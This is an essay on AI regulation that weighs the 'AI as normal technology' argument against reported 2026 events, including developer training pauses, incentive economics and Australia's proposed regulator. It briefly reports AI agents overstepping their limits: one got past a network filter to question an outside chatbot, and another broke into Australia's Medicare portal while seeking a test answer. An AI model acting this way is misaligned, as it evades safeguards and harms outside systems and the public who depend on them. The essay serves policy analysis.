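In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. But they also want regulation to strengthen this incentive.

The developers' behaviour in 2026 provides some support. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.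 These decisions were substantive because delays are expensive for companies competing to release better models.

The pauses are weaker evidence about the market, however. They came after break-ins and escapes by the companies' own agents had already done damage, and fear of new laws or lawsuits could explain them just as well as customers' preferences could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they overestimated companies' caution.

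Competition can also weaken safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's later pauses are consistent with this change, because stopping some training for a few weeks sets a company back much less than stopping development while rivals continue. The change shows that a developer with a public commitment to safety found this promise too hard to keep alone.

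A simple condition explains much of this mixed record. Suppose a control costs *c* and prevents expected harm of *H*, of which a share *s* would fall on the company. The company has a financial reason to buy the control only if

*s × H > c*

If a control costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm, a company that would bear all the harm gains $8 million by adopting it, but one that would bear only a tenth loses $1 million. Knight bore nearly all of its trading losses, whereas Australian officials had to investigate and repair the damage after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Companies will therefore tend to favour controls that protect themselves or make their products more convenient, such as auto mode in Claude Code. They have much less incentive to protect outsiders unless courts or regulators make them pay for the harm.

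### Sector rules or rules for agents

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should mainly invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose "extraordinary" interventions and judge a measure by whether it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, whether it burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and whether it bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

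Their main example of a poor policy is trying to keep advanced models out of circulation. Nuclear weapons controls were partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They think openly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so a ban would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. Better software and rewards for people who find weaknesses protect a hospital whichever model an attacker uses. Even before language models, programs that search for software flaws were far better than unaided people at some kinds of flaw-finding, and defenders learned to use them.

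The Medicare case gives this argument some support. Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated", and a better-protected portal might have stopped it. But resilience needs competent public bodies, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. They complain that the American government has done little even about transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support.

They wrote mainly about people who misuse AI, where restricting the developer restricts someone other than the culprit. In the Medicare case, the developer itself was running the agent. By their own criteria, a law requiring OpenAI to report the break-in would be quite ordinary, because it would respond to something that had happened, bind the company responsible and pass through parliament. Britain has for decades required safety reports for fuel depots, which is a more precautionary measure.

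Rules for particular industries would not have covered this case either. The agent was looking for an answer in a test, not trading shares, running a plant or treating patients, and it reached a health agency's server because the server was on the internet. A bank regulator can supervise agents in banks, but no industry regulator is responsible for an experimental agent that could reach systems in any industry. This is the best reason for giving developers of general-purpose agents some duties of their own, while sector regulators oversee the companies that use the agents.

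On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory standards and an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer could commit if its model did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Prosecutors would have less need to argue about what the agent, or anyone at the company, had intended. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation into the June break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime.

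According to Piper Alderman's summary, the parliamentary committee's final report recommends fixed deadlines for incident reports, independent audits, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems. The committee also wants someone to be accountable when an agent does work that a person or company would otherwise do. None of this was law in early December 2026. An Australian regulator would have trouble inspecting tests that a company runs in California, so the committee suggests that developers training models abroad could meet the same requirements through other countries' AI safety institutes.
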